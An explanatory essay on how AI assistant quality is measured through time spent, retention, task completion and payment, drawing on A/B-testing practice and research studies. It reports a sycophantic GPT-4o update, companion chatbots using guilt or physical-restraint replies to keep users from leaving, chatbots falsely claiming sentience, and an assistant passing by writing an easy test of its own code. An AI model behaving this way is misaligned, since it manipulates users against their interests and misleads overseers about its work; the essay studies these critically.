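# Time spent, return visits, task completion and willingness to pay as measures of AI assistant quality

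## The four measures and what they are meant to show

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks through ordinary conversation. A company that runs one must regularly decide whether a new version is better than the old one. It can't see how the assistant's advice works out in users' lives, so it relies heavily on what it can record: how long people use the assistant, whether they come back, whether they complete their tasks, and whether they pay.

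All four measures appear in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), a short public statement. The company played down time spent and clicks, and wrote that it cares more about whether users leave "having done what you came for". It tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it reasons that people come back to a useful product. It expects people whom ChatGPT really helps to subscribe and stay subscribed. OpenAI also said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. For example, a user whose agent books a doctor's appointment may not need to spend any time in the app.

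OpenAI is describing its own aims here, so the statement is weak evidence of how it weighs the four measures in practice. The statement does imply that people will return if their problems are solved, and that some of them will pay. That is plausible, but people also return because the first answer failed, and someone who has learned to solve a problem alone may have no reason to return.

### How companies log them

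Time spent means the minutes or messages a person uses an assistant for, per session or per month. A session is one continuous stretch of use, but companies define its end differently. Google Analytics, a common tool for measuring traffic on websites and apps, ends a session after 30 minutes without activity unless the site's owner changes the setting, according to Google's *[GA4] Session*. In Apple's *Metric definitions*, a session is any use of at least two seconds, and a user who leaves the app in the background and returns to it starts a new one. A person who asks a question, spends five minutes in an email app and comes back has therefore made one session by Google's default and two by Apple's rule, so session counts from two companies may not be comparable.

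Idle time can also distort measures of time spent. Google's *Measure sessions and user engagement* warns developers against code that keeps a session open after the user has walked away, because such "zombie sessions" inflate the average duration. With an assistant, it is just as easy to mistake useful time for idle time. Someone who spends 40 minutes testing the assistant's code in another window looks inactive while getting the full benefit of the answer.

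People can agree on a figure for time spent and still interpret it in opposite ways. Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* reported data from the analytics firm Apptopia for spring 2026, a few weeks after ChatGPT began to carry ads. Daily time per active user fell 18.3% between 2 March and 11 May, from 25.2 minutes to 20.6. Digiday treated this as a bad sign for the advertising business but noted that the data did not link the decline to the ads. By the reasoning in OpenAI's own statement, the same drop could mean that people were getting their answers faster.

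A return visit is a new session by someone who has used the assistant before. Companies measure return visits as sessions per user over a week or a month, or as retention, the share of a group still active after a set time. In the example in Google's *[GA4] Retention overview report*, four people visit a site for the first time on 1 October. Three come back on 2 October, two on 8 October and one on 31 October, so day-1 retention is 75%, day-7 retention is 50% and day-30 retention is 25%. Apple's *App retention* uses the same idea for installed apps but leaves out people who never open the app, which makes the percentages higher than if all installers were counted. Both count only activity on the exact day, so a person who uses the app on days 6 and 8 counts as absent on day 7.

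Retention is measured separately because the total number of users or visits does not show whether the same people are coming back. *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, 2010), by three researchers at Google, points out that a product could lose all its users every week and still show a rising number of weekly users if enough new people arrived. It also describes the surge in visits to Google Finance during the stock market collapse of September 2008. The total did not show whether the extra visits came from new users curious about the crisis or from existing users checking their investments in a panic, so the team had to separate the two groups.

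Task completion means whether the user got done what they came for, and time to completion is how long that took from the first request. Rodden and colleagues put both under the heading of task success, and they noted that it is often unclear from web logs which task a visitor had in mind. This is less of a problem for assistants, since users type out what they want. But success tends to happen outside the conversation, after the log ends, when the program runs or the landlord accepts the letter. A completion rate for an assistant is therefore usually an estimate.

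Payment leaves the cleanest records, which show subscriptions started, renewed and cancelled. Apple's *View subscription data* defines subscription retention as the number of subscriptions renewed in a period divided by the number due for renewal in that period. Apple also separates customers who choose to cancel from those it loses because a payment fails, which is sensible because an expired card is not evidence about the product. These records don't measure willingness to pay, which is the most a person would pay to have the assistant, or willingness to accept, which is the least the person would take to give it up for a set time. A renewal suggests only that the user values the assistant at the current price or more.

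### A/B tests

Companies use these measures mainly to compare versions of a product, usually with an A/B test. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe the method in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments. A company randomly assigns each user to one of two groups. The control group keeps the existing version and the treatment group gets the new one, and users stay with the same version across visits. The company logs what users do, computes the same measures for both groups and compares them. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version.

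Without the random split, usage data easily mislead. The chapter's example is Microsoft's Office 365, where customers who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel. Heavy use explained both, since people who used the software more ran into more crashes and seldom canceled. Similarly, if the people who chat longest with an assistant also renew most often, that does not show that longer chats cause renewals.

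Randomisation makes the comparison fair but does not determine what to compare. Kohavi, Tang and Xu call the chosen measure the overall evaluation criterion. It has to be measurable within the test, which often lasts a week or two, and the company has to believe, for reasons outside the test, that raising it will cause the long-term result it wants. A change to ad headlines on Microsoft's search engine Bing raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States. Bing still weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user, because judging by revenue alone would favour covering the page with ads.

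Sessions per user may well suit a search engine, but it is a doubtful measure for a product meant to teach people something. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) notes that more frequent visits are usually a strong sign that a change was useful, but that parents and teachers do not always welcome more screen time.

The best-documented failure of A/B testing in an assistant is the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in late April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company tries out candidate models on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because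 it had done well with users. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and called the launch the wrong decision. The test had correctly shown that users liked the model, but it had not measured whether the model was good for them.

The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that a company which picks its updates by A/B test will end up selecting models for their ability to keep users, even if nobody intends it. This requires only many rounds of testing and a criterion that goes up when people stay. OpenAI did not specify which patterns of use it looks at, so the strength of this pressure at the company is unknown.

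### Solved, better off, pleased

The GPT-4o episode shows that "quality" can mean several things: that an assistant solved the problem the user brought, that it leaves the user better off in a month or a year, or that it pleases the user now. OpenAI's August statement touches on all three. It mentions whether users did what they came for, whether the assistant is useful over the long term, and whether someone merely liked the answer in the moment.

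Approval and benefit often go together. A correct explanation of a lab result solves the problem, pleases the patient and leads to a better talk with the doctor. But users can also be pleased by a bad answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that an exchange leaves a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't their own, or acting against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This is evidence only about potential, since the researchers mostly could not see what users did afterwards, and people who rate answers may be unusual. It still counts against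 treating approval as a sign of benefit.

In less dramatic cases, an assistant can also solve a user's problem without leaving the user better off. An assistant that writes a student's essay helps the student meet tonight's deadline but teaches them nothing. Whether that matters depends on what the student wants from the course.

### Dependence and justified reliance

Dependence here means continued use driven by attachment, habit or lost ability rather than by a benefit the user would endorse on reflection. Heavy use of a good tool is no cause for alarm. The test of reflection comes from Askell and Carlsmith in *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and relying on the assistant is then fine. It may not be if they have said they want to become a better programmer. The document compares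 this with friendship, where we go back to a good friend because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to.

Losing a skill does not by itself amount to dependence in this sense. Sharma and colleagues see no loss of empowerment in a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. Ordinary users seem quicker to see dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand AI dependence, participants associated it with constant use, efficiency, delegation, fading abilities and a loss of confidence. The study also links the felt need to use a chatbot with distress when none is available. Of these, the distress and lost confidence point to dependence as defined here, whereas efficiency and delegation would describe any good tool.

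Researchers who study decisions made with AI advice use a narrower idea, appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how they measure it, describes it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. By this standard, a person who accepts everything a highly accurate assistant suggests will do well but still not be relying on it appropriately. The two ideas are separate, since someone could check every answer carefully and still be unable to get through a day without asking the assistant.

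Logs alone aren't enough to apply the reflective test. One programmer may open the assistant every morning because it saves an hour, and another because working without it now feels impossible, but both can leave identical records of time, visits and payments. To tell them apart, someone has to ask them or take the assistant away for a while and see what happens.

### Four invented assistants

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show how the measures work. One user has 10 problems a month, and four assistants handle them in different ways.

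The fast solver solves each problem in a single 3-minute session. The slow solver also solves every problem, but takes 12 minutes per problem, and the user has to come back a second time for half of them. The teacher has, in earlier months, taught the user to handle six of the 10 problems alone, and solves the other four in 5 minutes each. The prolonger solves every problem in 3 minutes, but then adds 10 minutes of chat each time and draws the user back for 10 extra visits of 10 minutes each.

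| Assistant | How the minutes arise | Minutes per month | Sessions per month | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonger | 10 × (3 + 10), plus 10 × 10 | 230 | 20 | 10 |
| Slow solver | 10 × 12 | 120 | 15 | 10 |
| Fast solver | 10 × 3 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Teacher | 4 × 5 | 20 | 4 | 10 (6 by the user alone) |

The assistants rank in the same order by time and by visits, with the prolonger first and the teacher last, although the user ends the month with all 10 problems solved in every case. The slow solver comes second on both only because it is worse at its job than the fast solver. By average session length, the prolonger still ranks first at 11.5 minutes, but the teacher, at 5 minutes, moves ahead of the fast solver, at 3.

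Retention depends on the period in which the company counts users as active. Suppose many such users start on the same day, and their sessions fall on separate, random days of a 30-day month. On day 7, about 67% of the prolonger's users would be active, 50% of the slow solver's, 33% of the fast solver's and 13% of the teacher's. If the company instead counted anyone active at least once in the month, all four assistants would score 100%.

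Task completion does somewhat better. Each assistant completes 100% of the problems the user brings to it, but the teacher's count of problems solved in the app drops to four because the log doesn't include the six that the user handled alone.

The table omits the time the teacher's lessons took in earlier months and the effort the user now spends on those six problems. The user might also enjoy the prolonger's 200 extra minutes. What the company earns from each assistant depends on how it charges. But if it ran an A/B test between the fast solver and the prolonger and judged them by sessions per user, the prolonger would win by two to one, even though it solved no more problems.

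## Time spent: value, compulsion and failure can look the same

In the invented example, the user spent 230 minutes in a month with the prolonger and 30 with the fast solver, although both solved all 10 problems. A company could still defend the prolonger by arguing that nobody forced the user to stay, and that people rarely spend almost four hours a month on something that is no use to them. This argument relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that we can learn what people want from what they choose.

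*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that online platforms rely on this inference almost everywhere, and that it can mislead even a company that wants only to make its users happy. The paper compares the company to the host of a party. A guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who looks only at how much was eaten will refill the bowl in either case. Refilling a bowl of salad would be safer, because guests are less likely to eat more salad than they want to.

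They had social media in mind, where the items are posts and videos. But their model requires only a stream of items and a user who can stop after any of them, so an item can also be a message to an assistant and its reply.

### A model of one session

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the user as two decision-makers sharing one body. One is thoughtful and looks ahead, and they take its preferences to be what the user really wants. The other is impulsive and reacts only to the latest item. Four numbers then describe a session:

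- v, the value per item, is the average benefit the thoughtful side gets from an item while it is still interested.
- W, the outside option, is what the user would have gained by doing something else in that time.
- q, the span, is the chance after each item that the thoughtful side wants to go on.
- p, the moreishness, is the chance that an item grips the impulsive side, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

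The session has two phases. While the thoughtful side is interested, each item brings a net benefit of v − W. The chance of losing interest after any item is 1 − q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the items are worth nothing to the user, but the user can leave only when an item fails to grip the impulsive side. Waiting for one adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W in time the user could have spent elsewhere. Adding the two phases gives:

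Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users know what a visit is worth to them on average. If that value is negative, users stay away and the session length is zero.

The table shows the results for W = 1 and v = 2, which means each item is worth twice what the user gives up for it.

| Version of the product | q | p | Items per session | Utility to the user |
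|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish than that | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 (no visit) | 0 |

Raising q to 0.95 doubles both the session length, to 20 items, and the benefit. Raising p to about 0.909 also doubles the session to 20 items, but the user gets no net benefit because the loss from the 10 wasted items cancels out the gain from the 10 good ones. A company that logs only session length records 20 items in both cases. A perfectly run A/B test wouldn't help, because it would correctly show that each change doubled the time people spent.

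Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only p, the value of p that makes sessions longest always leaves the user with zero utility, not just with the numbers in this example. As long as a visit is worth anything to the user, a small increase in p lengthens the session without driving the user away. So a company that wants the longest sessions will keep raising p until the visit is worth nothing. If it raises p any further, the user quits "cold turkey". The company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse for no visible reason.

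A moreish product can still be good for its users. Content that grips people is often more enjoyable too, and Kleinberg and colleagues work through a case in which value and moreishness rise together. Suppose v = 2 + p, with W = 1 and q = 0.9 as before. The user's utility then rises from 10 at p = 0 to a peak of 14.7 at a p of about 0.68, with sessions of 12 items. It falls after that, and a company that maximized session length would end up at a p of about 0.95, with 29.5 items per session and a utility of zero. An assistant with a lively style could plausibly follow this curve, since some charm helps people stick with a hard subject. Longer sessions go with higher utility only up to the peak, and a company can't tell from session length where the peak is.

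### What the model leaves out

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that moreishness is narrower than addiction. Models of addiction also include how past use changes what a person gets from using again or from stopping, but in this model nothing carries over from one visit to the next. The items are also independent of each other and do not adapt to the user during the session, whereas an assistant writes each reply in response to what the user has just written. The collapse in engagement depends on users knowing what their visits are worth. People who overrate their visits could keep returning even when the visits leave them worse off, and the company would not see engagement fall.

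The model's largest omission for assistants is failure. It treats every item as worth something for as long as the user is interested, but someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet often wants a single result and gets nothing from the exchanges before it. Suppose a working answer is worth 10 points to the user, each exchange subtracts 1 point, and the user keeps trying until a reply works. If each reply has a one-in-two chance of working, the average session lasts two exchanges and the user gains 8 points. If the chance is one in five, the average session lasts five exchanges and the user gains 5 points. If it is one in ten, the average session lasts ten exchanges and the user gains nothing.

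Here sessions get longer only because the assistant gets worse, not because users are impulsive. That is why the slow solver outranked the fast solver on minutes. Something similar happened at Bing, when a ranking bug made the results worse and people searched more. But real users also give up, which makes some failed sessions short, so a company can't assume that short sessions are good.

### Keeping people after they say goodbye

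Some chatbot makers have openly aimed for long conversations. The designers of XiaoIce, a social chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014, measured success mainly by the number of turns in a conversation. The makers of Chai, an app for chatting with invented characters, also aimed for longer conversations. This goal makes more sense for a chatbot that offers company than for one that does tasks, because people tend to continue conversations they enjoy, although there are other ways to get them to continue.

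*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user says goodbye. This is a good moment to study because the user has just indicated that they have had enough, so in the model above, whatever follows belongs mostly to the wasted phase. Goodbyes appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish. They were more common in longer conversations.

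The researchers then audited six popular companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They did this 200 times per app, for 1,200 goodbyes in all, and two of them judged whether each reply was manipulative. Overall, 31% of the replies were, or 37% without Flourish, which produced none. The rates for the other five apps were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai.

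The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot implied that it would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In a few it ignored the goodbye, and in some it described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm.

De Freitas and colleagues point out that these companies earn more when people stay longer, and they see the replies as exploiting the social awkwardness of leaving. The audit cannot establish that anyone designed the replies to do that. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and a character may be clingy because a user wrote it that way. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its makers had pursued long conversations, so that goal doesn't reliably lead to more of these replies.

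To test whether the tactics work, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a goodbye, and received one of six replies chosen at random. They could then leave or carry on for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app, ending with one of the same replies (the neutral one was worded slightly differently), and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

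| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

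Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. Hinting at one more thing had the largest effect, which De Freitas and colleagues describe as a boost of up to 14 times in engagement after the goodbye. The multiple is large partly because almost nobody continued after a neutral farewell. The hint kept people 82 seconds longer, which could still add up for a real app that can use it in every conversation.

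The researchers tested whether anger, curiosity, guilt or enjoyment could account for the extra engagement, and found that enjoyment and guilt explained none of it. Curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words but none of the extra time, which suggests that people wrote a sharp reply and left. This evidence is weaker than the random assignment itself, because people rated their feelings after the conversation, but a follow-up with 1,160 people supports it. After a 15-minute chat, those who got the hint rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, against 52 for those who got a neutral farewell, while both groups rated their enjoyment at about 57. The hint worked equally well after a chat of only five minutes.

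The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% replied politely, and some of those people reassured the chatbot that they would be back. A company would log all of these messages as engagement.

One weakness of the experiments is that the participants had not decided to leave. A pop-up told them to say goodbye, they were being paid, and they had only just met Jessie. It may be harder to keep someone talking if they have a train to catch, and easier if they have talked to the same companion every night for a year. The experiments provide little evidence about either case.

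Users may not punish every manipulative tactic by quitting. Three of the five tactics (the restraint, the plea and the demand for an answer) made people significantly more likely to say they would quit. The hint did not, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. So a company that tested these replies, favoured the ones that held people longest and dropped any that raised the risk of cancellation would end up with the hint. In the model, people stop visiting once their time is no longer well spent, but the hint wastes so little of their time on each visit that they may never reach that point.

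### Romance and claims of sentience

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. All of the logs contained signs of delusional thinking, such as the belief that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or woken a conscious being. One of the 19 died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, the model whose sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

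The team used a language model to label every message for 28 features, such as whether it expressed romantic interest or endorsed a delusion. On 560 message labels checked by human raters, the model matched the majority of raters 78% of the time. The team then compared how much longer conversations went on after messages with and without each feature, adjusting for each message's position in the conversation.

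Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot falsely presented itself as sentient. Conversations that included claims that the user's ideas had grand significance also tended to be longer.

These are correlations, and the cause could run in several directions. Moore and colleagues raise two possibilities. A user who has fallen for a chatbot will say so and keep talking whatever it replies, or long conversations may wear down the training that normally stops a model from claiming to be conscious. The chatbot also tended to follow the user's lead, and was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so. Only an experiment can separate these explanations. Other researchers have run a trial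 with models made to seek a relationship to varying degrees, which is covered with the evidence on attachment. Moore and colleagues' sample is also small and consists entirely of people who came to harm, so we can't use it to estimate how often such conversations end badly.

The logs are evidence against using time spent as a measure of quality, whether the heavy use was a cause or an effect. Some of these people sent tens of thousands of messages within a few months. A company that treated heavy use as a sign of satisfaction would have counted them among its most satisfied customers.

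### When more time may be worth it

In some products, more time spent can be a good sign. A tutor who has a pupil work through each step of a proof takes longer than one who hands over the answer, but the pupil learns during those extra minutes. The teacher in the invented example used only 20 minutes a month, but that was after the lessons had ended. During the lessons, its sessions might well have been as long as the prolonger's, and a company looking only at minutes could not have told the two apart.

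The time itself is a large part of what people want from companionship, which is why we don't usually think a shorter evening with a friend would have been better. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that talking to AI companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard.

Therapy also takes time, and the amount of treatment a patient receives is one of the more reliable predictors of improvement with human therapists. Moore and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had fewer symptoms after using a therapy chatbot than similar people on a waiting list. That trial supports giving people such a chatbot, but it doesn't show that longer conversations with it are better than short ones.

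The most direct evidence on that point comes from a study of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users over four weeks. At the start and end, users answered one question each about their satisfaction with life, their satisfaction with relationships, how well they slept, and how many days they had left home in the past week. They also rated whether they and Ash were working towards agreed goals, which is part of what therapists call the working alliance.

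All the scores improved a little, including life satisfaction, which rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and days out of the house, which rose from 4.83 to 5.10 a week. Because flattering chatbots can inflate self-belief, the researchers also asked whether users thought they had special abilities, and that score stayed the same.

They then tested whether four measures of use predicted where people ended up, given where they had started.

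| Measure of use over four weeks | Median user | Predicted better daily functioning? | Predicted a stronger working alliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with at least one session | 19 | Yes, on all four questions | Yes |
| Number of sessions | 36 | Yes, on all four questions | Yes |
| Total minutes | 2,341 | Yes, on all four questions | Yes |
| Messages sent | 510 | No | Yes |

The effects on daily functioning were small. Ten extra days of use was associated with a final life satisfaction score about 0.27 points higher on the 10-point scale. After allowing for the starting score, none of the measures accounted for more than about 1.2% of the remaining differences between users.

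Van Swearingen and colleagues conclude that coming back regularly matters more than talking at length, and suggest that designers encourage regular use without trying to change how long conversations last. That may be right, but the data support it only loosely. They tested each measure separately, and people who have more sessions also tend to spend more minutes in total, so the result for minutes may only reflect how often people came. They did not test the average length of a session. The contrast with messages is also weak, because more messages went with slightly higher life satisfaction too, and that result fell just short of statistical significance.

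The recorded minutes look unreliable. Users logged an average of nearly three minutes for every message they sent. They may have spent some of that time reading and thinking, but some of it may have passed with the app open and nobody using it, even though the researchers capped the counted length of each session at two hours.

Two of the study's four researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The lead researcher received a stipend from the company, and the fourth disclosed pay or funding from it. The company has an interest in showing that people who use its product more do better. The researchers are open about this and about the study's main weakness, the lack of a control group. People often start using a mental health app when they feel particularly bad, and many of them would have felt better four weeks later anyway.

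The study also left out everyone who had stopped answering the questions by week four. They may have stopped because Ash did not help, or because they felt well and no longer needed it. Those who remained used Ash on 17.7 days on average, compared with 12.4 in a random sample of users who were still active in the fourth week. If many of the people who left early had recovered, the true link between use and benefit could be weaker than reported, or even reversed. The study therefore makes it plausible, but does not establish, that time spent is a good sign in an app built for therapy. It does not support counting minutes in a general assistant, which people mostly use for other purposes.

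### What an average hides

Companies usually publish time spent as an average, as OpenAI did when it released its first figures on teenagers in October 2026. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* describes early results from ChatGPT for Teens, the version that the company automatically applies to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI had good reason to want a low number, because two months earlier Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children.

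An average of 15 minutes, though it sounds modest, could describe a million teenagers who each spend a quarter of an hour on homework, or a million who mostly barely open the app while a few stay on it all evening. If 2% of teenagers, or 20,000 in a million, spent three hours on ChatGPT on a given day, they would account for 3.6 of the 15 minutes, or about a quarter of all the time that teenagers spent there.

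Independent data suggest that use is this uneven. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reported on a study that measured how long American children and teenagers used AI apps on their devices. The average was 2.23 minutes a day on weekdays and 2.71 at weekends. The median was 0.18 minutes a day, or about 11 seconds, and the heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes. The average is more than 12 times the median, so it doesn't describe typical use or the heavy use that would worry a parent. These figures are much lower than OpenAI's, but the two sets aren't comparable because the study included children as young as four and counted only the use it could record on their own devices.

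A company that wanted to know whether its users benefit from the time they spend would therefore do better to look at the heaviest users separately. Even then, it would need to interpret the minutes, because a student who spends three hours on ChatGPT the night before an exam and one who spends three hours there every night because they have nobody else to talk to would both fall into OpenAI's 2%.

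OpenAI reported that in nearly half of the conversations in which ChatGPT suggested a break to a teenager, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. The company offered this as evidence that the reminders work. But some of those conversations would have ended in that time anyway, and we can't tell how many without a group of similar teenagers who got no reminder. In more than half of the conversations, the user carried on, either because they were absorbed in something useful or because they found it hard to stop.

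Short use can also go badly. On the day OpenAI released its figures, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported on more than a dozen test accounts it had set up as teenagers. Geo News reported that when these accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, ChatGPT for Teens often alerted the parents late or not at all, and did not reliably suggest a crisis line. OpenAI replied that much of the testing had probably happened before the parental controls were fully active, and Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Either way, a conversation like that can take less than 15 minutes, which would lower the average.

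## Task completion: was the problem solved, and how fast?

The ranking bug at Bing, mentioned above, shows why a company might want to count solved problems instead of activity. During an A/B test, the bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) reported in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People searched again because the first results hadn't helped, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked good by comparison. Bing's executives had made its share of all web searches and its revenue per search two of their top goals, so the bug counted as an improvement by those goals.

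Kohavi and colleagues explained the result by splitting a month's queries into three factors:

Queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The first factor can't be used to compare versions in an A/B test, because the company decides how many users get each one. The second should go up, assuming that satisfied users come back more often, which the next section discusses. The third should usually go down, because someone who finds the answer quickly needs fewer queries.

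Suppose 1,000 users each make 10 visits a month and enter 2 queries per visit, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that increases queries per visit to 2.2 raises the total to 22,000. If users then get frustrated and make only 9 visits a month, the total drops to 19,800, below where it was before the bug. A test that lasts a week or two could easily end before that drop appears.

Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count queries per task, but Bing had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began, so they used queries per session instead. Their rule was to minimise that number, provided the user completes the task, and to raise sessions per user. The condition is essential because queries per session also fall when the results are so bad that people give up after one search. A company therefore has to know whether the user completed the task to apply the rule.

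### Silent exits

Search engineers use the term "good abandonment" for when a user leaves without clicking because the answer was already on the results page. For example, someone who searches for the weather in Oslo can read the temperature at the top of the page and leave. A search engine that treated every search without a click as a failure, on the theory that the user saw nothing worth opening, would misclassify these searches.

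Most successful chatbot sessions end without a click, because the answer is in the conversation. If a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, receives four steps and closes the app, they may be trying the steps. They may also have decided the advice was wrong, asked a rival chatbot, or been interrupted. The log is the same in each case. A "thank you" is only weak evidence of success, because people also say it out of politeness when they haven't been helped.

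### Four ways to detect completion

Companies can try to resolve this ambiguity in several ways, and each can go wrong in both directions.

| Method | Counts a failure as a success when | Counts a success as a failure when |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | The answer is wrong but convincing | The answer works but the user expected more |
| Run an automatic check, such as a software test | The test doesn't cover what the user needed | The test has a bug or demands more than the user did |
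| Have a language model grade the transcript | The answer reads well but fails in use | The answer helped in a way the grading instructions didn't foresee |
| Look for a repeat request within, say, seven days | The user gave up or went elsewhere | The user comes back with a new question on the same subject |

Asking users is the most direct method, but their ratings depend heavily on what they expected. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each use one of six OpenAI or Anthropic models for three tasks: recreating an image, drafting an outreach message and inventing funny acronyms. Each person first saw a web page introducing their model, but for two-thirds of them the page described a stronger or weaker model than the one they got.

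People who expected a stronger model rated it higher at the start, and using it narrowed the gap without closing it. How the model was described had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model's real capability. The quality of the work did not significantly predict how each person's ratings changed between the start and the end. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the figure was −0.01 for ratings of usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for ratings of intelligence. Whether the model had met the person's expectations was a stronger predictor, at 0.47 and 0.50 respectively.

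Those numbers probably overstate the contrast. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its grades correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.30. The human raters agreed with each other no better than that. Grades this noisy would hide part of any real link between the quality of the work and the participants' ratings. The participants also rated the model in general rather than reporting whether a particular task was done, and someone whose program crashes will notice regardless of what they expected.

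An A/B test avoids part of this problem, because users who don't know which version they have should bring the same expectations to both. Different expectations can still distort comparisons between rival assistants, or between the months before and after a heavily advertised launch.

An automatic check, where one exists, is usually better evidence than an opinion. If a user asks for a function that sorts dates, the company can run it on some dates. But there is no such test for a condolence letter, and code can pass every test and still be too messy for colleagues to accept. An assistant that writes both the program and its test can also pass by writing an easy test.

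For tasks without such a check, a company can have a language model grade the conversation. *SkillChain* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a grader at Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's Chinese shopping sites, where an assistant answers questions about photos that shoppers upload. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the replies on four points. The researchers then took pairs of replies from two versions of the assistant and compared Gemini's preferences with those of human annotators.

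The noisiest of the four scores is Tool Call Rationality, which measures whether the assistant used the right tools, such as product search, in the right order. Its initials, TCR, are easy to misread as "task completion rate". In the table, Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, so 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect.

| What the model graded | Agreement with human annotators | Cohen's kappa |
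|---|---|---|
| Tool Call Rationality (TCR) | 63.79% | 0.32 |
| Layout and relevance of product cards | 96.20% | 0.88 |
| Content quality | 96.67% | 0.91 |
| Following the assistant's rules | 90.54% | 0.72 |
| All four combined | 82.35% | 0.62 |

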